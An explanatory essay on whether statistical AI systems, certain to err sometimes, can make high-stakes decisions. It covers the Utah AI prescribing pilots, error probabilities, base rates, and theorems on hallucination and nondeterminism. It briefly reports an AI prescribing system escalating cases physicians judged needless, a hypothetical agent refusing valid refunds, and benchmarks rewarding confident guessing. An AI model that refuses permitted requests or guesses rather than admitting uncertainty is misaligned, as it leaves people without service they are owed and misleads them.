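# Can statistical AI systems make high-stakes decisions if they are certain to make errors?

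## The argument from guaranteed error

Statistical AI systems are computer programs whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules. Examples include programs that estimate from old cases whether a new claim looks fraudulent, the software that steers driverless cars, and the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A program that computes a pension from a birth date and a contribution record is not a statistical AI system, because somebody wrote each step, and anybody can check the result against the rule. Statistical AI systems are wrong some of the time, so some people conclude that they should not decide matters of life, liberty or livelihood, however useful they may be as advisers.

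Legislators already face this question. American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In January 2025 Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, that would let an AI system count as such a professional under federal drug law. Under the bill's text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, a state statute must authorise the system to prescribe the drug, and the Food and Drug Administration, the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices, must have approved, cleared or authorised the system. The bill itself sets no accuracy requirement and does not require a doctor to review the prescription. In April 2026 LegisLetter's tracking page, *H.R. 238*, listed no cosponsors and no action since the bill was referred to committee.

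Utah has moved faster. State officials can waive laws for AI companies, and in January 2026 a chatbot called Doctronic began handling prescription refills under such a waiver (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In October another company, Nolla Health, began offering initial prescriptions for acne. Some House members, however, want to bar AI from denying insurance coverage on grounds of medical necessity, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026).

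### Decisions, errors and harm

An automated decision is one that takes effect without a person having judged the case. If a person judges the case first and can reject the output, the output is only advice. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how Nolla's pilot moves from advice to automated decisions. A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go to the pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. The app's decisions are therefore automated from patient 101 onwards, although every prescription still carries a clinician's name and the software need not have changed.

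An error is an output that differs from the correct one for that case. This definition is hard to apply because often the only available stand-in for the correct output is another fallible judgement. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that in the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, the system recommended renewal in 72% of requests, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and whether the system was wrong depends on what that information would have shown. Doctronic had earlier told the state that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. That figure does not contradict the 91%, because it came from the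 company's own review of a different task, but both measure agreement with physicians rather than correctness.

A system can flag a case it should not, which is a false positive, or miss one it should flag, which is a false negative. Doctronic's system flags a request by escalating it to a physician. It did this in the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overcautious. By their judgement, about 9 in every 100 requests went to a doctor needlessly. In about 6 in every 100, the system would have renewed the prescription and the doctor would not have. A needless escalation causes the patient some delay, while a wrongly approved renewal might leave a drug interaction unnoticed.

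Harm is the damage done when someone acts on an error that nobody catches in time. Most errors do less harm than they could, and some do none. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed the disagreements between the system and clinicians as "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk", and recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. This is weak evidence about unsupervised use, because a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request.

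### The argument in five lines

With those terms in place, the case against letting such systems decide looks like this:

1. Any system that learns from data errs with some probability.
2. Used often enough, it will almost certainly err.
3. In high-stakes domains some errors are unacceptable.
4. Nothing around the system can adequately prevent, bound or repair those errors.
5. So a system that learns from data should not decide in high-stakes domains.

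Mathematicians have proved several versions of premise 1, and premise 2 is arithmetic. Most of the disagreement is about the word "unacceptable" in premise 3. If it means that no rate of such errors is tolerable, however low, the argument needs very little else, but it would also rule out much of ordinary medicine. If it means that the rate must stay below some limit, as safety standards usually require, the argument depends mainly on premise 4, a claim about engineering, human review and law that could be true of some systems and not others.

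The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that whoever decides in the system's place will do better. Patients can come to harm without an AI system too, for example by running out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment.

### Why repetition makes an error nearly certain

Suppose a system errs with probability p on each decision, and suppose its errors are independent, so that a mistake in one case makes a mistake in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that it gets one decision right is 1 − p. The chance that it gets n decisions right in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

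1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a system that errs once in 1,000 decisions, p is 0.001. Its chance of making at least one error in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. That chance rises to 95% over 3,000 decisions and above 99.99% over 10,000. Reducing the error rate to one in 10,000 only delays this, so the chance of at least one error reaches 63% after 10,000 decisions instead of 1,000.

Assuming that errors are independent favors the argument in one respect, because it makes at least one error more likely than if errors cluster. Copies of one program share its flaws, so their mistakes tend to occur together. In the extreme case, a single hidden defect spoils either all 1,000 decisions or none. The chance of any error is then only 0.1%, but if the defect is present, all 1,000 decisions are wrong. The expected number of errors is n × p, here exactly one, whether or not the errors are independent.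 An agency worried about a few scattered mistakes would judge the two cases very differently from one worried about a catastrophe.

Premise 2 concerns errors of any kind, but premise 3 concerns only unacceptable ones, so the formula must use the probability of an unacceptable error. If a system errs once in 1,000 decisions and only one error in 1,000 is unacceptable, then p for an unacceptable error is one in a million. The chance of at least one such error is then about 0.1% in 1,000 decisions and reaches 63% only after a million. A million decisions is a modest number for a national agency or a popular app, so the argument still holds for them, but it may not hold for a hospital department.

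The formula applies to people as well as machines. A caseworker who misjudges one file in 1,000 has the same 63% chance of at least one misjudgement over 1,000 files, and no one proposes abolishing caseworkers for that reason. Anyone who wants to exclude statistical systems but keep human judges and doctors needs a different reason. Two possible reasons, both testable, are that the machine's mistakes are harder to notice and that one faulty model affects more people than one careless official could.

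### A benefits agency with a 98% accurate system

A hypothetical benefits agency screens 1,000,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its system catches 95% of the fraud and wrongly flags 2% of the honest claims. It therefore catches 9,500 fraudulent claims, misses 500, and wrongly flags 19,800 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
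| Honest claims | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

The system correctly classifies 9,500 fraudulent claims and 970,200 honest ones, a total of 979,700, so it is 98% accurate. But 19,800 of its 29,300 flags are on honest people's claims. A claimant who knows only that the system flagged her claim should put the chance that the flag is correct at about 32%.

The cause is the base rate, the share of fraud among all claims. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 2% of the honest claims produces more flags than catching 95% of the fraudulent ones. If fraud made up 10% of claims, the same system would produce 95,000 correct flags and 18,000 wrong ones, so about 84% of its flags would be right. With fraud at 1%, the agency would have to cut the share of honest claims it flags from 2% to about 0.96% for half its flags to be correct.

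Another reason accuracy is a poor guide here is that a useless system can be more accurate than the real one. A system that flagged nobody would miss all 10,000 fraudulent claims, but it would still be 99% accurate because it would be right about all 990,000 honest ones.

The harm from the 19,800 false positives depends on what happens after a claim is flagged. If the agency stops payment at once, 19,800 honest claimants lose income until the mistake is corrected. If a caseworker reviews the file while payments continue, most of those claimants may never hear of it, but the agency has 29,300 files to read. At half an hour each, that is 14,650 hours of work, and tired caseworkers may start to approve flags without checking them properly. The 500 false negatives cost money in either case. Because the same errors can cause such different harm, premise 4 matters a great deal to the argument,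 and the 98% figure settles little.

### Who holds the argument, and how firmly

The writers who come closest to making this argument accept different parts of it. Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), take the mildest view in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*. They accept a weak form of premise 1, that perfect accuracy is "intrinsically hard to achieve" for systems that learn statistically. But they point out that perfection was never the goal in successful applications such as advertising, fraud detection and weather forecasting, where a system is useful once it beats the existing method. They add that even in medical diagnosis, "we tolerate a lot of error".

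They worry about products that people expect to behave like ordinary software. In their terms, a system that does a task correctly 90% of the time is capable of it but not reliable, and a travel agent that books the right city nine times in ten will fail as a business. They doubt that the techniques that reach 90% will reach 100%. The article is two years old and its account of what models can do is dated, but its point about aims still holds. That point needs care when applied to benefits, because wrongly stopping a benefit may leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a bank customer whose card payment is wrongly queried usually only has to make a phone call.

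Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a harder line on fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human in the loop. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February during a contract dispute with the US department, he refused to supply the company's models for such weapons and wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for that use today. He called partially autonomous weapons vital and allowed that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defence, but wrote that the guardrails they need do not exist yet. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable.

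So Amodei asserts that premise 4 is true now and expects, or at least hopes, that it will stop being true. (His refusal to support mass domestic surveillance, in the same statement, rests mainly on civil liberties.) He gave no failure rate and no threshold for sufficient reliability, so the claim is hard for outsiders to check. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war, replied by calling him a liar with a "God complex", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The department rejected Anthropic's limits on 27 February, and Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the decision as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

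Carlos Gershenson, a systems scientist at Binghamton University, made the argument about medicine in an article that The Conversation (2025) published on 11 December. He writes in the headline only that AI's errors "may be impossible to eliminate", but his argument rests on a limit that better engineering of the model would not remove. *The Art of Misclassification* (Franco, Febres and colleagues, 2025), a study he wrote with three co-authors, argues that overlap between categories in the data limits the accuracy of every possible classifier, whatever its design and however many examples it learns from. If two patients have identical records and need different drugs, no model using only those records can reliably get both right. A doctor with only the same records could not either, but a doctor can ask another question or order another test, and a machine can too if its designers allow for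 it.

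## Why a learned system cannot be free of error

Under premise 1, any system that learns from data errs with some probability. People who call that error "guaranteed" can mean different things. They may mean that the information about a case doesn't determine the correct answer, that the developers had too few examples, or that the cases have changed since training. Some computer scientists also claim to have proved that no engineering could produce a perfect language model. Each claim has its own assumptions, and few imply anything about the size of the error, which is what a hospital or a benefits agency most needs to know.

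### When the data do not settle the answer

Suppose two illnesses, A and B, are equally common among a clinic's patients and need different treatments, and the only evidence is one blood measurement. Among patients with A, the readings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among patients with B, the distribution is the same except that its mean is 2. The best possible rule picks whichever illness makes the reading more likely, so it diagnoses A below 1 and B above 1. But 15.9% of patients with A have readings above 1 and, by symmetry, 15.9% of patients with B have readings below 1, so even the best possible rule misdiagnoses 15.9% of patients.

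Statisticians call this figure the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible rule for the information available. That rule picks the most probable answer in each case, so its chance of error is 1 minus the probability of that answer. The Bayes error is the average of this chance over all cases, but the chance varies widely between patients. At a reading of exactly 1, the two illnesses are equally likely. At 1.5 the probability of B is 73%, and at 3 it is 98%. Most of the errors come from readings near the cut-off, so a system that can pass those cases to somebody else will make fewer errors.

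With this one reading, no model can get its error rate below 15.9%, not even a vast neural network trained on every patient who ever lived. Adding different measurements can lower it. If the clinic adds a second measurement that separates the illnesses equally well and varies independently of the first, the Bayes error falls to 7.9%. With four such measurements it is 2.3%, and with nine it is about 0.1%. Repeating the same blood test helps much less if the readings overlap because the patients themselves differ, since repeats average out only the instrument's noise.

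The Bayes error counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a clinic may not want to. If missing B is much more dangerous than wrongly diagnosing it, the clinic might lower the cut-off to 0.5. It would then miss 6.7% of patients with B instead of 15.9%, but it would wrongly diagnose B in 30.9% of patients with A. The overall error rate would rise to 18.8%, which the clinic could still be right to accept.

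Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, write that inherent uncertainties in data make mistakes unavoidable. This is true wherever such uncertainty exists, including in most diagnosis and in any prediction of what a person will do. But a birth date and a contribution record fully determine a pension, so the Bayes error of that task is zero, and a system that learned the pension rules from examples could in principle apply them perfectly. The overlap between categories that Franco and colleagues describe therefore depends on the task and its data, and it limits hand-written programs as much as learned ones.

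### Too few examples

Even when the inputs determine the answer, a learned system has been fitted to only some of the possible cases. Learning theorists usually guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system's error rate on new cases will be at most ε. This is called a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, where δ is the chance that the training examples were so unrepresentative that the error rate exceeds ε.

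A simple version takes only a few steps to derive. A developer has M candidate rules, one of which is perfect, and keeps any rule that fits all n training examples. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a share ε of cases. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all n examples with probability below (1 − ε)^n. There are fewer than M bad rules, so the chance that any of them slips through is below

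M × (1 − ε)^n.

The developer needs enough examples to bring this below δ. With a million candidate rules, an ε of 1% and a δ of 1%, that takes 1,833 examples. Cutting ε to 0.1% takes about 18,400, ten times as many. Cutting δ to one in a million while ε stays at 1% takes only about 2,750. In this setting, raising confidence takes far fewer additional examples than raising accuracy, and no finite number of examples brings the guaranteed error rate to zero.

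The derivation assumes that one candidate is perfect, that every training example carries the correct answer, and that the examples are independent draws from the same population as the cases the system will handle in use. Without a perfect candidate, the developer can only hope to come close to the best one available, and the best may be poor. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two words before it. After "completely out of", such a model has no information about whether the sentence began with "She" or "He". If the two openings are equally common, it must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text its developers collect.

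A better model can correct this sort of error, but not the Bayes error. When Kalai and his co-authors asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

### When the cases change

The assumption that fails most often is that training cases and later cases come from the same population. When they don't, the difference is called distribution shift. Suppose the clinic buys a new analyser that reads one unit higher than the old one. Readings for illness A now centre on 1 and those for B on 3, but the system still uses the old cut-off of 1. It misdiagnoses half the patients with A and 2.3% of those with B, so its overall error rate is 26.1%. Moving the cut-off to 2 would bring that rate down to the Bayes error,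 which is still 15.9%. But nobody could have learned from the old readings that the cut-off would need to move.

According to Gorban and colleagues, data in real operating conditions are practically never independent draws from one fixed distribution. This undermines the finite-sample guarantee, though it does not show how much worse the results will be. Some data change more than others: fraudsters change their methods once an agency starts catching them, while blood chemistry changes very little from year to year.

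Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues from distribution shift that any system working in an open-ended world will sometimes generalise wrongly. His reason is that no finite experience guarantees that the future will resemble the past. He uses the example of Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same hour every day and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered. Xu thinks training a second model to catch the errors would not solve the problem, because that model would also have to generalise to new cases.

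The argument works against anyone who promises perfection. But its conclusion that the system will be wrong does not follow from its premise that nothing guarantees the system will be right. Xu himself accepts that errors can become rare when the new cases resemble the old ones. How closely they resemble them has to be judged for each use, and an agency can partly control this by restricting which cases the system receives.

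### The diagonal argument

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and uses them to produce new text. Researchers call its plausible but false outputs hallucinations. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no model design or training data can eliminate them. The paper treats a model as a computable function, meaning a program that takes any text and returns another text after finitely many steps. It assumes that each input has exactly one correct output, and that the model learns only from examples of inputs paired with correct outputs.

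The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It numbers every model at every stage of its training as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, and numbers all possible questions the same way. It then defines the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's, and so on down the diagonal of a table with models as rows and questions as columns.

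| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Defined as correct | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. The second theorem strengthens this result, since one mistake among infinitely many questions would hardly matter. It defines the correct answer to each question as different from the answers of every model numbered up to and including that question's number, so model 5 is wrong on question 5 and every later question. A third theorem gives the same result for any single computable model.

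The argument is weak here because it defines the "truth" as whatever contradicts the models. The theorems show that for every model there is some possible set of correct answers on which it errs infinitely often, but not that the correct answers about drug doses or benefit claims form such a set. The proof also does not depend on the model having learned from data. A hand-written payroll program is a computable function too, so somebody could define a truth on which it fails infinitely often. The proof therefore gives no reason to exclude learned systems while keeping conventional software.

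Xu and colleagues also name some real problems that exceed the models' computing power. One is listing every string of length n made from two letters. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter and passes a thousand trillion at n = 50. Another is deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. No fast program can always do this if P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture in computer science, is true. People cannot reliably solve these problems either, and "I cannot work that out" would be a correct reply to both.

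The three computer scientists draw a conclusion from their theorems that is very close to the argument from guaranteed error. They write that without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases and human control, language models "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making". They call this a direct corollary, but the theorems do not show that the errors would occur on questions that come up in the safety-critical task, or often enough to matter. The conclusion is also limited to models without external aids. They concede that their third theorem does not apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge, and that a model which never answers never hallucinates. Their conclusion therefore leaves premise 4 open.

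### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) ask how often errors must occur. Their result concerns calibrated base models. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers fit a model to predict the text of a very large collection of documents. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of cases in which it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain.

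The facts in question are arbitrary, such as who ate which sandwich where last Tuesday. No rule connects them, so a model cannot work out a fact that was missing from its training data. The first step is to estimate how much probability belongs to these missing facts. If one document is removed at random from the training data, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else is exactly the share of documents whose fact occurs once. A new document should therefore contain an unseen fact about as often. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

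A calibrated model must assign some probability to statements absent from its training data, and the amount is about equal to the share of training documents containing a fact that occurs only once. The model cannot distinguish the true statements from the false ones, and plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber unseen truths, so nearly all of this probability falls on falsehoods. If 2 million of 10 million training documents contain a fact that occurs only once, about 20% of the statements of this kind that a calibrated base model generates should be false. The exact lower bound, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, subtracts three corrections from that share: the degree of miscalibration, a term that shrinks as the ratio of falsehoods to facts grows, and 7/√n for n documents, which is about 0.2 percentage points here.

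The proof assumes that the documents are drawn independently from a source that never changes, that each contains at most one such fact and no false ones, and that the model generates text without a prompt. The first few assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice, since real training data contain falsehoods and the world changes. The proof also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true, which restricts the theorem to facts without a pattern.

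This restriction excludes much of what a high-stakes system would need. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear many times in its training data, or on systematic ones such as arithmetic. They also see no clear statistical argument that a model must err about a document supplied with the question, because checking its answers against the document could filter out mistakes. A system that decides a benefit claim from the claimant's file is closer to this last case than to recalling what a stranger ate for lunch. They warn that their result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", because later training can reduce hallucinations, although it makes the model less well calibrated.

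### Telling true statements from false ones

Kalai and Vempala extended the result in 2025 with two colleagues at OpenAI. Kalai and colleagues relate the errors a model generates to its errors on an easier task, classifying statements as valid or not. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training source and the other half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier. If it gives a statement more than a certain probability, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that

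generation error rate ≥ 2 × (classification error rate) − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration.

The proof considers two kinds of classifier error. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model has given that statement a probability above the threshold, which adds directly to the chance of generating a falsehood. If the classifier rejects a true statement, the model has given it too little probability. In a calibrated model, other statements below the threshold must receive the missing probability, and most of it goes to false statements because true ones are few.

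A question about a person's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates as possible replies and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 10% of the items in a test of telling valid replies from wrong ones, it must generate errors at a rate of at least about 19.5%. For the birthdays of people who never appear in the training data, the classification error is necessarily large, so the generation error is too. The generation error can be close to zero for Einstein's birthday, which appears often.

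The theorem assumes error-free training data, and it sets a minimum error rate only if miscalibration is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that miscalibration is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve the score that pretraining maximises. But later training optimises for other goals, and a system does not have to be a calibrated imitator of text. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Because this system never hallucinates, they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

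That system shows that hallucination can be avoided, but it would be a rather unhelpful assistant. Bowen Xu objects that nobody wants an intelligent machine that can only repeat its records, and that abstaining on everything new gives up the ability to generalise. This objection is serious for a chatbot but weaker for a system that approves routine prescription refills, because somebody else can take the remaining cases. Some of the hallucination in current models may also result from how developers score them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that does not.

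### Infinitely many errors, almost never met

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still be very unlikely to get the next one wrong. Suppose question 1 makes up half of all the questions a system receives, question 2 a quarter, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong only on the questions after number 20 is wrong on infinitely many questions, as the diagonal argument requires. But the chance that the next question is one of them is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

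In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply to the diagonal argument. They first strengthen its result by constructing a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. (No program can compute that truth, since such a program would itself be a model without errors.) They then prove that, even for such a truth, a suitable learning procedure can bring the probability of error below any chosen ε, with any chosen probability short of certainty. They argue that the data or the algorithm, rather than the diagonal argument, explains any hallucinations that cause trouble in practice.

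Their theorem also requires that the training inputs be independent draws from the same distribution as the later ones, that each come with an acceptable answer, and that there be enough of them. To know in advance how many are enough, the developer also needs to know, for each length, a minimum for the share of inputs that are shorter. Without this information, the probability of error still eventually drops below any target, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples that will take. For any learner and any fixed number of examples, there is some assignment of correct answers and some distribution of inputs that would give the learner at least a one-in-three chance of an error rate of 25% or more.

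The theorem does not help in building a reliable system. The learner in the proof memorises its training examples and returns a blank for anything else. To succeed in the worst case, it needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with input length. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible inputs of 20 characters, and a patient's history is much longer than that. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no algorithm avoids this exponential growth unless it exploits some structure in the problem. They expect that real language has such structure and that practical models therefore need far less data. That is plausible, but it means their theorem gives no error rate for any model in use.

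The "enough data" condition may also be hard to meet for rare facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in collections with a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones, a constant share of the items often appears only once, however large the collection grows. A low average error rate can also hide a severe failure. If a model is wrong only about patients with a metabolic disorder that affects one in 10,000, its probability of error is 0.01%, but it is useless for those patients. Suzuki and colleagues justify the word "negligible" by comparing such errors to the very improbable sequences that engineers safely ignore in data compression. They accept that the standard may differ by field, and a hospital cannot ignore patients because their conditions are rare.

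### The theory in 2026

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace calibration with a simpler property, the innovation rate, which is the share of a model's outputs that do not occur in its training data. Under assumptions close to those of Kalai and Vempala, they prove that a model that produces any new outputs will very probably hallucinate, at a rate close to its innovation rate. For example, if at most one in 1,000 unseen statements is true, then with 95% probability at least 98% of the model's new statements are false. More data alone does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

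The fixed, high error rate that this result seems to imply comes mostly from its assumptions. The framework counts a statement as a fact only if it could occur in the source of the training data, and it assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. The second assumption fails for a model that has learned to add, because the model can tell a true unseen sum from a false one. The experiments are also small. Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews, and people and other language models judged whether the output could pass for a review. The innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate, but they leave open whether this would hold in modern language models. They add that feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination even while a model keeps innovating.

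*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies a more abstract game. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a collection the algorithm knows, and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string that is in the language but that the adversary has not yet shown. Earlier work showed that if the collection is countable, meaning its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, an algorithm can stop making errors after finitely many steps.

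For larger, uncountable collections, the lowest achievable error rate depends on the collection. In some, the algorithm can never stop making errors permanently, but its error rate can still fall toward zero. For example, an algorithm that erred only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would make 20 errors in the first million steps. For any rate above zero, up to and including 100%, there is a collection for which that is the lowest rate any algorithm can achieve. In one collection, the adversary can prevent an algorithm from ever producing a correct string. Panigrahi and colleagues also note that an algorithm can keep its error rate low by repeating a few correct strings, much like the model that always replies "I don't know". None of these rates can be applied to a commercial system, because nobody knows which of the collections, if any, resembles medicine or benefits law. But the results rule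 out a universal minimum error rate in this setting, since the best achievable rate depends on what the algorithm knows about the task beforehand.

### The version of premise 1 that survives

The claim that a system has a nonzero probability of error is well supported if the system must give a definite answer in every case and works with incomplete information or in changing conditions. Medical diagnosis, predicting human behaviour and driving all meet these conditions, and for the first two the Bayes error alone establishes the claim. The claim does not extend to every system that learns from data, because a learned system could be perfect on a closed task whose inputs fully determine the answer, or could abstain whenever it has no reliable answer. Few of the systems that people worry about are like that, so these exceptions do not weaken the argument much.

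The arguments that a learned system will make some errors do not show that its error rate is high or fixed. A system that errs once in 1,000 decisions and one that errs once in a billion both satisfy premise 1.

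## Whether randomness is what makes the systems unreliable

A system can give the same output every time and still be wrong, and some procedures that rely on chance almost never fail. Yet people often argue that language models are unfit for serious decisions because they are nondeterministic, meaning that they can give different outputs for the same input. A pension program returns the same figure every time, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently from one day to the next. If this variation were the main problem, engineers could go a long way towards solving it, because they know how to remove most of it.

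### Fixed and random, right and wrong

The deterministic pension program is right if its programmers copied the law correctly, but a deterministic program can also apply a wrong rule, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did between 2015 and 2019. The scheme looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The program would count her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight. Unless she produced payslips to disprove this, she would owe money for the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, and running the program again would produce the same debt.

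Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, two former public officials who argue against handing government decisions to AI, write that Robodebt pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, later found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". People had written its averaging rule by hand, so a ban on systems that learn from data would not have stopped it. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also describe a self-learning system in the Netherlands that wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. It treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of risk. This error was systematic, so averaging the results of repeated runs would not have removed it.

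A random procedure, on the other hand, can be extremely reliable. Encryption software needs very large prime numbers, and it commonly checks candidates with the Miller–Rabin test. To test an odd number n, the program repeatedly halves n − 1 until it reaches an odd number d, which takes s halvings. It then picks a random whole number a between 1 and n − 1 and divides a^d by n. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, the candidate passes the round. Otherwise the program squares the remainder up to s − 1 times, replacing each square with its remainder after division by n, and the candidate passes if n − 1 appears. A candidate that fails is certainly composite, meaning it has factors other than 1 and itself.

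The number 91 is not prime, because it is 7 × 13. Halving 90 once gives 45, so the program raises its pick to the 45th power and divides by 91. If it picks 10, the remainder is 90 and 91 wrongly passes. If it picks 2, the remainder is 57 and 91 fails. Of the 90 possible picks, 18 let 91 pass.

Mathematicians have proved that a composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible picks, while a prime passes for all of them. A composite number therefore has at most a 4^−k chance of passing k rounds with independent picks, which is less than one in a million for ten rounds and less than one in a trillion for twenty. As with the benefits agency, the base rate matters. If one candidate in 1,000 is prime, ten rounds could let through about one composite for every 1,000 primes, and twenty rounds about one for every billion primes.

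The primality test errs with some probability, so it satisfies premise 1, yet few people would call it unreliable. Its guarantee depends on the error bound holding for every composite number and on each random pick being independent of the earlier ones. Repeated runs of a language model share the same training and often make the same mistakes, so taking a vote among them has no comparable guarantee.

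Systems can also be both random and unreliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical airline customer service agent, a language model connected to the booking system. A passenger asks for a refund. In five attempts under identical conditions, the agent approves the request three times and refuses it twice, so some of its answers are wrong whatever the refund policy says.

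### Fixed software fails at unpredictable times

Even a deterministic program can look random to the people who depend on it. Butler and Finelli explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software does not wear out, so any fault in it is there from the start. For a given input and internal state, it is always right or always wrong. But inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order, so failures do too. If each input has the same probability of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of inputs by the same formula that supports premise 2.

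The two NASA researchers had conventional software in mind, such as programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Their point also applies to the clinic's rule of diagnosing illness B whenever a blood reading was above 1. A reading of 1.2 always produced the same diagnosis, but the rule still misdiagnosed 15.9% of patients. Nobody could know whether the next patient would be misdiagnosed, because the randomness came from which patients arrived at the clinic.

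Determinism makes testing more informative. A fixed program that handles an input correctly once will do so again unless the program or its internal state changes. A random system with an 80% chance of success on each trial of a task will pass five trials in a row only about a third of the time. Engineers can also reproduce a fixed program's failure while they look for the cause. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically, and these advantages help explain why. But Butler and Finelli conclude that, even for fixed programs, testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates in practice.

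### Where a language model's variation comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it samples one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can adjust the sampling with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always produce the same text, although in practice it often doesn't.

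*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to computer arithmetic. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

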